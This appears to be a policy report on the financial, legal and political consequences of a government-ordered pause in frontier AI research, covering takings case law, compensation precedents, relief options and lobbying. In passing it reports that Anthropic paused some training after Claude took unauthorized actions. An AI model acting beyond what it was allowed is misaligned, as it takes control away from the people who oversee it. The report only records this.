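
### Why they might spread

Nobody knows exactly who would take the losses, and that is the strongest reason for concern. The Fed found that large companies can support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect" on their own balance sheets. Michael Barr, one of its governors, warned that investors may sell more widely when the mood changes because "it is hard to know where risk resides". For example, a fund manager who cannot tell which data center debts are safe might sell all of them.

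Investors might also rush to withdraw money from private credit. According to 樊志菁, business development companies, funds that lend mainly to smaller firms, were already limiting withdrawals in November, and more money was leaving them than coming in. Such limits keep a fund from having to sell loans cheaply, but they can prompt investors in other funds to ask for their money sooner. If the funds stopped making new loans, companies with no connection to AI would find it harder to borrow.

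Banks lend to private credit funds as well as to data centers, so a bank could lose money on a site it never lent to if it had lent to a fund that did. The Fed's $1 trillion figure includes loans to private credit vehicles, so adding the funds' AI loans to the banks' exposure would count some of the money twice.

Life insurers borrow heavily by past standards, and hedge funds' borrowing is at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013. Hedge funds that had to repay their lenders could sell government bonds and shares along with AI debt, which could spread losses to markets that a pause would not otherwise affect.

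The same few companies also back many deals. Google supplies Anthropic, owns shares in it and guarantees some of its rent. If Anthropic failed, Google could lose money on all three at once. Google could afford that, but Oracle or a chip maker with falling sales might find it harder to absorb the losses from several failures in the same year.

In September and October, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked 23 people at banks, funds and other firms about risks to the financial system, and 87% named AI, up from 50% of 20 people in the spring. The surveys were small, and the answers don't represent the Fed's own view. The answers also cover risks such as overpriced shares and AI-driven cyberattacks, so they provide little evidence of concern about a pause in particular.

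A research pause that left existing models on sale would probably cause heavy losses for the owners of financially weak landlords and neoclouds, and for some of their lenders, but not a banking crisis. A pause that also stopped sales would be much more dangerous, because many of these borrowers would lose the payments they rely on to repay their debts at the same time. Regulators could reduce the danger in either case by collecting the main contracts and guarantees before announcing an order, so lenders would not have to guess which borrowers were safe.

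## Whether governments would owe compensation

The US government would probably owe developers nothing under the Constitution for a research pause that let them keep selling their existing models. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and seizing property nearly always counts. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, calls Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to take half the stock of AI firms "a pretty obvious case of confiscation". Under a research pause, by contrast, developers would still own their chips, models and contracts but would be limited in how they could use them. Courts require compensation for such a limit only if it goes so far that it amounts to a regulatory taking, and owners seldom win these claims.

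### How courts decide whether a rule goes too far

The usual test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transp. Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city's landmarks commission had refused to let the owners of Grand Central Terminal build a 55-story office tower above the station. The Court held that the refusal was not a taking. It weighed how much the rule cost the owners, how far it upset the specific expectations behind their investment, and what kind of action the government had taken. On the last factor, a physical invasion is more likely to be a taking than a program that shifts economic costs and benefits for the common good.

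A judge hearing a developer's claim would look at the size of the loss. For the hypothetical $5 billion cluster, a one-year research pause would cost about $1.4 billion (27% of the price) if the research machines stood idle, or about $0.7 billion (14%) if most of them served customers at $3 an hour.

In the United States, an owner usually isn't owed compensation when a regulation causes a small loss in a property's value. In *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), a federal law had kept an apartment complex in a low-rent housing program about five years longer than its owner had planned, which lowered the property's value by about 18%. An appeals court refused compensation and noted that courts had not found a taking where the loss was under 50%.

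A developer could argue that training models was legal when it bought the machines, but a court would ask whether it was reasonable to expect that to last. Developers have told their own investors that governments might restrict them, which would weaken their case. So would a pause that applied to every developer and was meant to protect the public, because it would look like ordinary regulation. A company would have a stronger argument that it was bearing a cost the public should share if the order targeted it alone, like the one that took Fable 5 off the market in June.

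Courts skip this balancing when a rule leaves land with no economic use. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that such a rule is a taking unless older property or nuisance law already forbade the banned use. The owner had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before the state banned building on them, and the trial court found that the ban had made them worthless.

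Developers would struggle to use this rule because it requires a total loss, and even a 95% loss does not qualify. The rule also protects land more than movable property such as chips. The Court wrote that an owner of such property should know that new regulation "might even render his property economically worthless", at least if its only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. That passage does not fit accelerator owners exactly, because they often rent their machines out instead of selling them. But their loss would still be far from total if the machines could serve customers.

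*Lucas* also gives the example of a nuclear plant that turns out to sit on an earthquake fault. The state could order its removal without compensating the owner. A government might make the same argument about a dangerous training run, but it would have to show that existing law already treated such a danger as a nuisance. That would be difficult while experts disagree about how likely the danger is.

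The Court considered temporary bans in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Officials had stopped most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they wrote a plan to protect the lake. The landowners argued that losing all use of their land for that period was automatically a taking. The Court disagreed, partly because land recovers its value once a ban ends. But it said that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism". New York's halt on data center permits is limited to a year, as is one in Gibraltar, Michigan, that a developer is challenging in court, according to CBS News' *Data center developer accuses Gibraltar city officials of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium*.

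The reasoning about land doesn't work as well for chips. If rents fell 18% a year, as they have for Nvidia's A100, an accelerator would earn about 41% less after 32 months. A developer could argue that even a temporary pause permanently takes part of a chip's useful life. Three dissenting justices in *Tahoe-Sierra* compared the building ban to a forced lease, which the government would have to pay for. Accelerators have a rental market, so a court could easily price such a lease. But the majority's approach would still require the court to consider everything the machines could earn, including from customers during the pause.

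### The gold mines that closed in 1942

The closest precedent for a research pause is the War Production Board's October 1942 order to close nonessential gold mines, which shut down most of the industry. Copper and other metals were scarce, and officials hoped gold miners and their equipment would move to mines that produced those metals. Owners had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except maintenance. The smallest mines could stay open. The order lasted almost 33 months.

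Six companies won in a lower court, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958). The government only wanted the mines to stop using scarce workers and equipment. It had not occupied them and had no use for the gold. The Court held that losing the most profitable use of property is not necessarily a taking, and that temporary economic limits were "insignificant" compared with the lives and freedom people lose in war.

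A research pause would resemble this order because the government would want to stop an activity, not to take the machines for itself. The pause would be milder, since developers could keep selling existing models, whereas a closed gold mine could sell no new gold.

The obvious difference is that the gold mines were closed during a war. Courts have refused compensation for wartime losses, and some of those refusals would be much harder to justify in peacetime. For example, when the US Army destroyed oil depots in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese, the Supreme Court denied the owners compensation and attributed their loss to "the fortunes of war", in a ruling excerpted in Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*. But in *Penn Central*, a peacetime case, the Court listed the gold mine closures among its examples of orders that were not takings, so the precedent has some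 force outside war.

Developers could also point out that gold does not deteriorate in the ground, while chips go out of date. The mine owners had a similar complaint and still lost, even though a Senate committee had found that the damage to some of them might be irreparable.

Justice Harlan's dissent would be more useful to a developer. He wrote that the government had obtained everything it wanted from the mines once they lay idle and released their miners, and that it should not escape paying because it had skipped "the ceremonial step of planting the American flag" on them. In 1951, the Court had made the government pay for a coal mine it had formally seized during a labor dispute. Recent justices have sided with property owners more often than those of 1958 did, so more of them might accept Harlan's view today. But he relied on the mine owners' loss of all profitable use of their property,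 and a research pause would leave developers some profitable use of theirs.

The owners did no better in Congress. In 1943, the Senate passed a bill to protect them from their creditors, but the House never voted on it. Bills to compensate them also failed. A 1952 law gave them more time to sue, but they sued and lost. The government had estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million, roughly $350 million to $700 million in today's money.

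### Contracts that a pause would frustrate

Cloud companies, landlords and chip makers would have weaker claims than developers, because a research pause would hurt them mainly through their contracts with developers. The leading U.S. Supreme Court case on such losses is *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate from a mill at below the market price. In 1917, the government requisitioned all the plate the mill would produce the following year and told it not to fill Omnia's order. Omnia put its loss at $990,000.

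The Court accepted that the contract was property but held that the government had not taken it, because the contract was "not appropriated but ended". The justices worried that if they decided otherwise, the government would owe money on an "appalling number" of contracts, since it had taken over railroads, shipyards and steel mills during the First World War.

A pause would raise the same problem. If the government paid the cloud company, its landlord and the landlord's lenders in full for one developer's missed payments, it would compensate the same loss several times.

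The government does have to pay if it takes over a contract for its own benefit. In *Brooks-Scanlon v. United States* (1924), a federal shipping agency took over a buyer's contract for an unfinished ship and got the ship at the old, low price. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken the buyer's rights and owed it their value. If a pause order let a federal laboratory use Anthropic's reserved machines at Anthropic's contract price, Anthropic could make a similar claim. If the machines stood idle, Anthropic's position would be closer to Omnia's.

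MIRI's proposed treaty falls between those cases, because it would require owners to move large clusters into monitored facilities. If the government controlled the facility and decided who could use the chips, a court could treat the move as a seizure even though the owner kept legal title. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court required payment when the government made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. Inspecting chips in place would carry less legal risk.

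### Promises and permits

A developer would have a much better case if the government had promised to bear the risk. In the 1980s, US regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising to let the buyers count goodwill, an accounting asset, toward the capital the law required. Congress ended that treatment in 1989, leaving some of the buyers short of capital. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts. Glendale Federal, one of the banks in the case, eventually won $381 million.

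Encouraging companies to invest is not a promise to pay them if a later law stops their work. In *After the AI Crash* (2026), Asad Ramzanali, who studies technology policy at Vanderbilt University, describes an executive order by President Trump that encourages federal agencies to support data centers with loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives. A company that built a data center because of that policy would have no *Winstar* claim, though it probably would if it had a federal contract that promised such payment.

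Encouragement can still affect how much the government pays for property it takes. *Omnia* discussed an earlier case in which a company had built a lock and dam at the government's invitation. When the government took the lock, it had to pay for the tolls the company would have collected as well as for the structure. That doesn't help a developer whose property the government doesn't take.

Even a signed contract with the government might not protect a developer from a general pause. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man sued after a federal embargo on rail shipments delayed delivery of silk he had bought from the government. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government was not liable as a seller for "public and general acts" it took as a sovereign. A pause that bound every developer would normally count as such an act. The main opinion in *Winstar* was less willing to excuse the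 government when a law largely served to free it from its own contracts.

Permits matter more in construction halts. In November 2026, voters in Trenton, Ohio, banned data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts. The property company Prologis, which was already building a 250-megawatt one there, sued, arguing that its permits and spending gave it a right to finish (Giella, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*, 2026). Another company is seeking $30 million from DeKalb County, Georgia, because it says the county promised it could build a data center and then imposed a moratorium (WSB-TV, *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium*, 2026).

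A federal judge dismissed a Tennessee developer's challenge to a data center moratorium partly because the developer had described its property rights inconsistently, although it can sue again (Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). AI developers don't need a permit to train a model, so they could not argue that a research pause had canceled one. They could make that argument if Congress created a licensing system and then stopped licensed work.

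If a pause order made developers reveal trade secrets, they could make a separate claim for compensation. Musk's company xAI has argued that a California law takes its trade secrets without compensation by requiring developers to publish high-level information about their training data, according to Lawfare. Inspectors enforcing a pause might need far more sensitive information, so lawmakers would have to limit who could see it.

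### What Germany and the Netherlands paid

European governments have closed many power plants by law, sometimes long before the plants wore out. How much compensation the governments paid depended heavily on their earlier promises and how much notice they gave.

| Closure | Payment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| German nuclear plants | €2.43 billion to four companies | Settlement after court rulings |
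| German lignite (brown coal) plants | €4.35 billion for two companies | Negotiated contract |
| German hard coal plants, first auction | €317 million for 4.8 gigawatts | Companies' own bids |
| Hemweg coal plant, Amsterdam | €52.5 million | Almost no time to prepare |
| Newer Dutch coal plants | No compensation for the ban | About ten years' notice |

In 2002, Germany limited how much more electricity each nuclear reactor could produce. In late 2010, it extended reactors' lives by 12 years on average. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it reversed the extension and set closing dates. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the 2011 changes were not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired the companies' property. But it required compensation for some of the electricity promised in 2002 and for investments that companies had made in reliance on the extension.

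Under the 2021 settlement, €2.285 billion went to claims over the electricity promised in 2002. Claims from companies that had invested because of a recent government policy received €142.5 million, less than 6% of the total. AI developers' best comparison is with those companies, because they have no official allowance of training comparable to the promised electricity.

Germany agreed to pay RWE and LEAG €4.35 billion to close their lignite plants, under a contract in which the companies gave up the right to sue. Because that sum was negotiated, it doesn't establish what a court would have ordered. Owners of hard coal plants instead submitted bids for how much they would accept to close. The first auction cost about €66,000 per megawatt, well under the maximum of €165,000. A government could use a similar auction to pay owners to idle their AI accelerators, starting with the lowest bids.

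The Dutch parliament banned coal power in 2019 but let the newest plants burn coal until 2030. RWE and Uniper, which had opened two of those plants in 2015 and 2016, asked for compensation. In 2022, a court in The Hague accepted that the ban interfered with their property but refused to make the state pay. The judges found that the companies could have foreseen stricter limits on carbon emissions when they decided to build. The long transition also gave them time to earn money or switch to other fuels. Vattenfall's older Hemweg plant had to close at the end of 2019, and the government compensated Vattenfall.

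A research pause ordered after an accident might give developers only a few days' notice, which would strengthen their claim to compensation under the Dutch reasoning. But a one-year pause would cost them much less than a permanent ban, and most of their business could continue during it.

### Claims by foreign owners

Investment treaties give some foreign owners another way to seek compensation. Many promise investors fair treatment and payment for expropriation, and let them take a government to international arbitration. Vattenfall, which belongs to the Swedish state, claimed about €4.7 billion from Germany for its nuclear plants. It dropped the claim under the 2021 settlement, before the arbitrators had ruled, and received €1.425 billion, about 30% of its claim.

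RWE brought a €1.4 billion treaty claim against the Netherlands over its coal plant. RWE dropped the claim after Germany's highest civil court ruled that companies from one EU country cannot bring such cases against another. Uniper withdrew its own claim as a condition of a German government rescue.

Few of the largest foreign investors in American AI could easily bring a treaty claim against the US. SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi have put large sums into OpenAI, but the US has no investment treaty with Japan or the United Arab Emirates. Singapore's state investment fund GIC, which owns shares in Anthropic, could bring a claim more easily because Singapore's trade agreement with the US allows arbitration.

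A foreign investor seeking compensation for a pause would have a difficult case. Methanex, a Canadian chemical company, claimed about $970 million after California banned a gasoline additive made from its product. A tribunal rejected the claim in 2005. It held that a nondiscriminatory rule for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is not an expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor that it would not regulate. A pause backed by evidence of danger and applied equally to domestic and foreign companies would probably meet that standard.

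Smaller countries could face a greater risk of compensation claims if they hosted American companies' data centers and had signed treaties protecting those companies. The prospect of a large claim might discourage a government from joining an international pause, even if the government expected to win. Countries negotiating a joint pause could also agree to bar investors from bringing treaty claims over it.

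### Relief that governments could choose to give

Court-ordered compensation would come too late to help a developer survive a pause. The gold mine owners lost their case 13 years after their mines could reopen, and the German utilities waited ten years for their settlement. A government that wanted to prevent bankruptcies in the first year would have to offer help before it knew what it owed, even if it turned out to owe nothing.

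Promising compensation in advance can increase what the government eventually pays. Suppose a new data center costs $10 billion and would bring in $11 billion without a pause, a profit of $1 billion, but only $6 billion with one, a loss of $4 billion. If investors think there is a 30% chance of a pause, they expect to lose $0.5 billion on average and don't build. If the government promises to cover three-quarters of any loss from a pause, they expect to gain $0.4 billion and do build. Taxpayers would then pay an average of $0.9 billion for a project that investors would otherwise have rejected.

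The government could avoid most of this rush by limiting relief to equipment that companies had bought or ordered before it announced the relief. If it set a future cutoff date, companies would hurry to place orders. Refusing all relief could also cause a rush if owners expected a later rule to exempt whatever they had already built. In *Tahoe-Sierra*, the Supreme Court warned that if governments had to pay for every moratorium, some would stop using them, and landowners would then build quickly before new rules arrived.

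| Form of relief | Who gains most | Who pays | Effect on building beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | Owners of idle machines, then their lenders | Taxpayers | Strong if it covers new projects |
| Loan guarantee | Lenders and weak borrowers | Taxpayers, if borrowers default | Strong if lenders expect it |
| Government rental of idle machines | Owners, and researchers who use them | Taxpayers | Depends on the rent |
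| Public cloud from bankrupt data centers | Researchers, and lenders who get another bidder | Taxpayers | Weak if the government buys cheaply |
| Wage support | Workers | Taxpayers or employers | Weak |
| Charge on AI services | Owners of stranded assets and their lenders | AI customers | Strong unless limited to old projects |

Direct payments are quick, and a government can keep them small by covering continuing costs instead of lost profits. Interest on the hypothetical cluster is about $23 million a month, while idling its research machines costs the developer $114 million a month. Paying the interest would protect the lenders at a fifth of the cost of replacing the lost income, but the owner would still bear most of the loss.

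#### Loan guarantees

If a developer owed $1.2 billion for machines it could not use during a pause, the government could guarantee a loan for that amount. The developer would repay the loan if it survived the pause, and taxpayers would pay only if it defaulted. With a 10% chance of default and nothing recovered afterward, the expected cost to taxpayers would be $120 million.

Guarantees offered before a pause are more dangerous. OpenAI's finance chief said in 2025 that she hoped the federal government might guarantee financing for data centers and chips. As Ramzanali recounts, the company walked back the remark and the White House disavowed the idea. Lenders with a government guarantee have less reason to ask whether a project could survive a pause. A government that had guaranteed many such loans would also lose money by ordering a pause.

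Ramzanali opposes bailouts of AI companies and their financiers. He argues that if the government does give firms financial relief, the public should get something in return, such as shares. A company that accepted relief on those terms would have agreed to give up part of its stock, so the objection to Sanders's plan would not apply.

#### Buying or renting computing capacity

If the government rented idle machines, it would help their owners and give the public computing power for work the pause allowed, such as safety research or weather forecasting. Renting the 60,000 research machines in the hypothetical cluster for a year at $1 an hour would cost $360 million. After paying $72 million for electricity, the owner would have $288 million for interest and other costs. At $4 an hour, the government would pay $1.44 billion and the owner would lose nothing from the pause, so owners would face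 much less risk from building too much.

The government could also buy data centers whose owners had already failed. Ramzanali proposes this for an AI market crash, in which neoclouds and special-purpose vehicles might go bankrupt and have to sell their data centers cheaply. Public bodies such as the Energy Department's national laboratories could buy them and run a public cloud, renting out computing at reasonable prices alongside commercial services. He suggests expanding the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot program that gives researchers computing power, and warns officials not to bid prices up.

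The plan was not designed for a research pause, during which many data centers would stay profitable by serving customers. If a pause caused bankruptcies, the government would be buying assets whose value its own order had reduced, and owners might accuse it of using the order to buy them cheaply. It would have a better defense if it bid against other buyers at a court-supervised auction. A quick sale would also help, because chips lose value during a long bankruptcy. Shareholders would usually have lost their money before the auction, so the plan would give them little reason to overbuild. But lenders might take more risks if they expected the government to pay high prices.

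#### Wages

Ramzanali would also expand unemployment insurance and create public technology jobs after a crash. In a research pause, ordinary unemployment benefits would help a laid-off electrician far more than an AI researcher. California's maximum benefit is $450 a week, or $11,700 over the usual 26 weeks, which is under 4% of the researcher's $300,000 salary in the earlier example.

The government could instead pay part of researchers' wages if they moved to safety work. When Germany closed its coal industry, it also set aside up to about €5 billion to support older workers until they retired. Because such payments go to workers rather than data center owners, they give investors little reason to build another data center.

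#### Spreading the cost over customers' bills

US electricity restructuring offers a way to pay for stranded assets without using tax money. In the 1990s, many states let customers choose their electricity supplier. Utilities feared that competition would keep them from recovering the cost of expensive plants, especially nuclear ones. In 1995, the credit-rating company Moody's estimated the possible losses at $135 billion.

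Many states let utilities recover much of this money through a charge on customers' bills, including those of customers who had switched to a competitor. Some utilities got cash immediately by selling bonds backed by the future charges. California's three largest private utilities raised about $6 billion this way and used it to finance a rate cut for homes and small businesses.

Lawmakers could add a similar charge to sales of existing AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI together sell about $118 billion of services a year at their recent pace. A 2% charge would raise nearly $2.4 billion a year, enough to repay about $18 billion of bonds over ten years at 5% interest. Developers that had built cautiously might object, because their customers would help pay for competitors' idle machines.

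The utilities also had a stronger claim to help than AI developers would. Regulators had limited their profits and required them to serve every customer in their area, so utilities argued that changing the rules after they had built the plants was unfair. Developers, by contrast, chose how much computing to buy and could keep whatever profit they made. Even the utilities had no general constitutional right to recover their spending. In *Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania stop a utility from charging customers about $35 million for planned nuclear plants that it later canceled, although the spending had been reasonable at the time.

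## How the costs turn into political resistance

Companies that cannot count on compensation have good reason to stop a pause from becoming law. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group facing large losses organizes more easily than a large group whose members would each gain a little. People in the large group can enjoy the benefit without helping to win it, so most leave the work to others.

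Suppose a $50 million campaign would lower the chance of a research pause by one percentage point. A developer that would lose $20 billion in a pause would gain $200 million on average from the campaign, so it should fund the campaign even if it has to do so alone. Now suppose the pause would make each of 340 million Americans safer by an amount worth $3,000. A $50 million campaign that raised the chance of a pause by one point would be worth about $10 billion to them together but only $30 to each, so none of them would have a financial reason to fund it alone.

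Companies can also leave it to others to fight a pause. A bank with a few AI loans might let Nvidia do the lobbying. But a handful of firms have so much at stake that they would probably act whatever the rest did.

### Who would fight which order

| Group | Loss in a research pause | Loss in a construction halt |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Expected growth, which makes up most of their share price | Computing capacity that arrives late |
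| Chip makers | New orders | New orders |
| Hyperscalers | Fees for training machines, and value of their stakes in developers | Growth, though their finished sites become scarcer |
| Neoclouds and their lenders | Payments from weak tenants, and value of the chips | Money in unfinished sites |
| Shareholders | Growth they have already paid for | Less, unless the halt is national |
| Building trades | Jobs on later projects | Jobs at once |
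| States and towns | Tax on equipment that falls in value | Tax from sites that nobody builds |

Chip makers have the most consistent reason to resist, because they lose orders either way and cannot make up the income by selling existing models. Shareholders together have a great deal at stake, but millions of them hold their shares through pension funds and may not know it, so fund managers are more likely to lobby than savers.

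Building workers are also numerous, but they already have unions. Olson thought that organizations formed for another purpose, such as bargaining over wages, could lobby as a by-product, since their members pay dues anyway.

A pause would often put less tax revenue at risk than officials suggest, because many states have exempted data centers from sales tax. *Resolved*, a guide for student debaters, cites estimates by the watchdog Good Jobs First that data center tax breaks cost Georgia about $2.5 billion a year, Virginia $1.6 billion and Texas $1 billion. Some local governments do depend on the industry. Loudoun County, Virginia, gets more than a third of its general revenue from data centers, mostly through a yearly tax on the computers inside them. A research pause would leave those computers in place but could lower their taxable value.

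A proposed statewide halt in Maine failed over a single project. Both houses of the legislature voted to stop new data centers of 20 megawatts or more until late 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April 2026. In her letter, quoted in *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* (Urwin, 2026), she called a pause "appropriate" and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project in the town of Jay. Lawmakers elsewhere have tried to avoid such fights by sparing projects already under way. A Maryland bill would exempt fully permitted sites, and one in Georgia would exempt contracts signed before it took effect.

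### What the industry's money achieved in the midterms

AI companies spend little on lobbying compared with what they have at stake. Meta reported to Congress that it spent about $26 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million, which is less than Anthropic now takes in every half hour.

Much larger sums went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The biggest AI network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry's super PACs wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. A rival network, Public First, supports regulation, and its political arm received $20 million from Anthropic in February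 2026.

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) traced both networks' spending through election records. The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state lawmaker who had written an AI regulation bill, in one New York House primary. Bores lost, but he said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

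Leading the Future then held back much of its money. By October 26, it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The AI industry's super PACs lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", though it has an interest in saying so. The candidates may also have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

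Win rates can hide such failures. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, most of it crypto money. Fairshake, the main crypto network, had a 92% win rate because it backed so many safe candidates. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Money can still influence politicians who never face an attack ad. White thinks much of the super PACs' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them, which the losses have weakened. But a state lawmaker who saw $21.3 million spent on the Bores race might still hesitate to sponsor an AI bill.

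None of this spending directly tested support for a pause, because the two networks were fighting over regulation. Anthropic, which helped fund the side that wants more regulation, opposes a full pause. Supporters of a pause have no backer with comparable money, as Olson would have predicted.

### What the bills in Congress would stop

The three bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford described in December would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Two bills by Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies in the House go further. None of the five has become law.

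| Proposal | What it would stop | When it would start or end |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Models the government finds dangerous | |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models without approval | |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Dangerous models and, if the regulator chose, fast growth in capabilities | Most measures start after 18 months |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligent AI, systems with "precursor" traits and advanced AI development | |
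| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | New and expanded AI data centers | Ends when Congress passes safeguards |

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would mainly affect model releases, so developers could keep their training hardware in use while they waited for approval, but the delay would cost them sales. The SAFE AI Act could lead to something closer to a research pause if the regulator set a strict limit on how fast capabilities could grow.

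The superintelligence ban that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September includes a research pause. It could also force developers to take current models off the market if its list of precursor traits covered them, and *Reason* magazine argued in November that it would criminalize today's AI. Casar has since called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

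The data center bill, from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would halt construction. According to *Resolved*, the halt covers AI facilities above 20 megawatts that use very dense or liquid-cooled equipment, including expansions of existing sites. It would end only after Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its gains with workers and protect communities from higher power bills and environmental damage.

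Public accounts of these proposals describe no relief fund for developers, landlords or lenders. The closest thing to a transition period is the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay, which would give companies time to renegotiate contracts or place fewer orders, but also to lobby for repeal. A company with money at stake has more reason to fight a bill than to bargain over its details if the bill offers no relief.

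### Why New York and Texas acted anyway

New York stopped $10 billion of projects, and Texas, which had courted the industry, froze grid approvals and permits. These orders are still consistent with Olson's argument, because people who live near a data center can also be a small group with a lot to lose. They face noise, demand for water and sometimes higher bills, and they can all turn up at the same council meeting.

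*Resolved* reports that household electricity bills in Washington, DC, rose about $21 a month from June 2025, while data centers were driving up the cost of reserving power on the regional grid. Households notice such a rise much more easily than a small reduction in the risk of a catastrophe. In the first quarter of 2026, opponents delayed or blocked at least 75 data center projects worth $130 billion. The technology newsletter *Interconnected* counted 55 active halts in April and 183 by the time Texas had joined New York.

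The industry's debts have also given residents a reason to object. Sarah Babbs, an activist in Saline, Michigan, told the journalist Jasmine Sun that she feared AI was a bubble and that her town would have to clean up an abandoned site. Interconnected warns that this fear could be self-fulfilling. A data center earns nothing until it opens, so each delay makes its owner borrow for longer, and enough delays could cause the bust residents fear.

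Unlike data centers, AI research has no neighbors who would demand a pause. In June, Amodei called opposition to data centers "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). If he is right, some of the people who fought data centers might also support a research pause. But if they mainly want lower bills, a promise that technology companies will pay for their own power could satisfy them.

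The federal government has moved in the other direction. Trump combined September's voluntary safety accord with support for more data centers (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a national construction halt to waving a "surrender flag" to China.

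Large groups whose members each have little at stake sometimes defeat an industry, usually after a disaster. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress required drug companies to prove that their products worked. The companies had resisted this rule. A serious AI accident could have a similar effect, and could also weaken the industry's lenders and shareholders just as they tried to resist a pause.

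### Why developers might accept an order that binds their rivals

Developers are less united against restrictions than you might expect from their losses. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They came from several companies and included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, though the statement is sometimes taken for an Anthropic policy. A copy of the list saved on July 28 had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

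The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don’t want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their statement describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

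Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI developers' position to a problem in game theory. In a hypothetical case with two identical developers, each expects to be worth $100 billion if both race and $85 billion if both slow down. If only one slows down, it is worth $50 billion and its rival $120 billion. On these figures, both would rather race, and an order for both to slow down costs each $15 billion.

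Developers that also worry about an accident may support a mandatory slowdown. Suppose each would pay $30 billion to avoid the danger when both race, $20 billion when only one does and $5 billion when neither does. Racing together would then be worth $70 billion to each and slowing together $80 billion, so both would welcome an order that bound them equally. Neither would slow down alone, because that would leave it with $30 billion. A chip maker or lender that cares only about sales and repayments would still oppose the order, which may be one reason Amodei and Jensen Huang disagree about a slowdown.

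Anthropic's stated conditions for a pause fit this reasoning. According to Lawfare, the company said in June that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop together and be able to check on one another. Lawfare contrasts this with a 2023 open letter that asked every developer to stop training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

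In September, after pausing some of its own training, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. Amodei then proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek a deal with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that coordination would let companies pace themselves without giving up their commercial advantage. In November, he proposed a legal speed limit that would prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves.

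Companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. Days after Amodei's September essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, while Altman saw no need to wait for one. A mandatory pause would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

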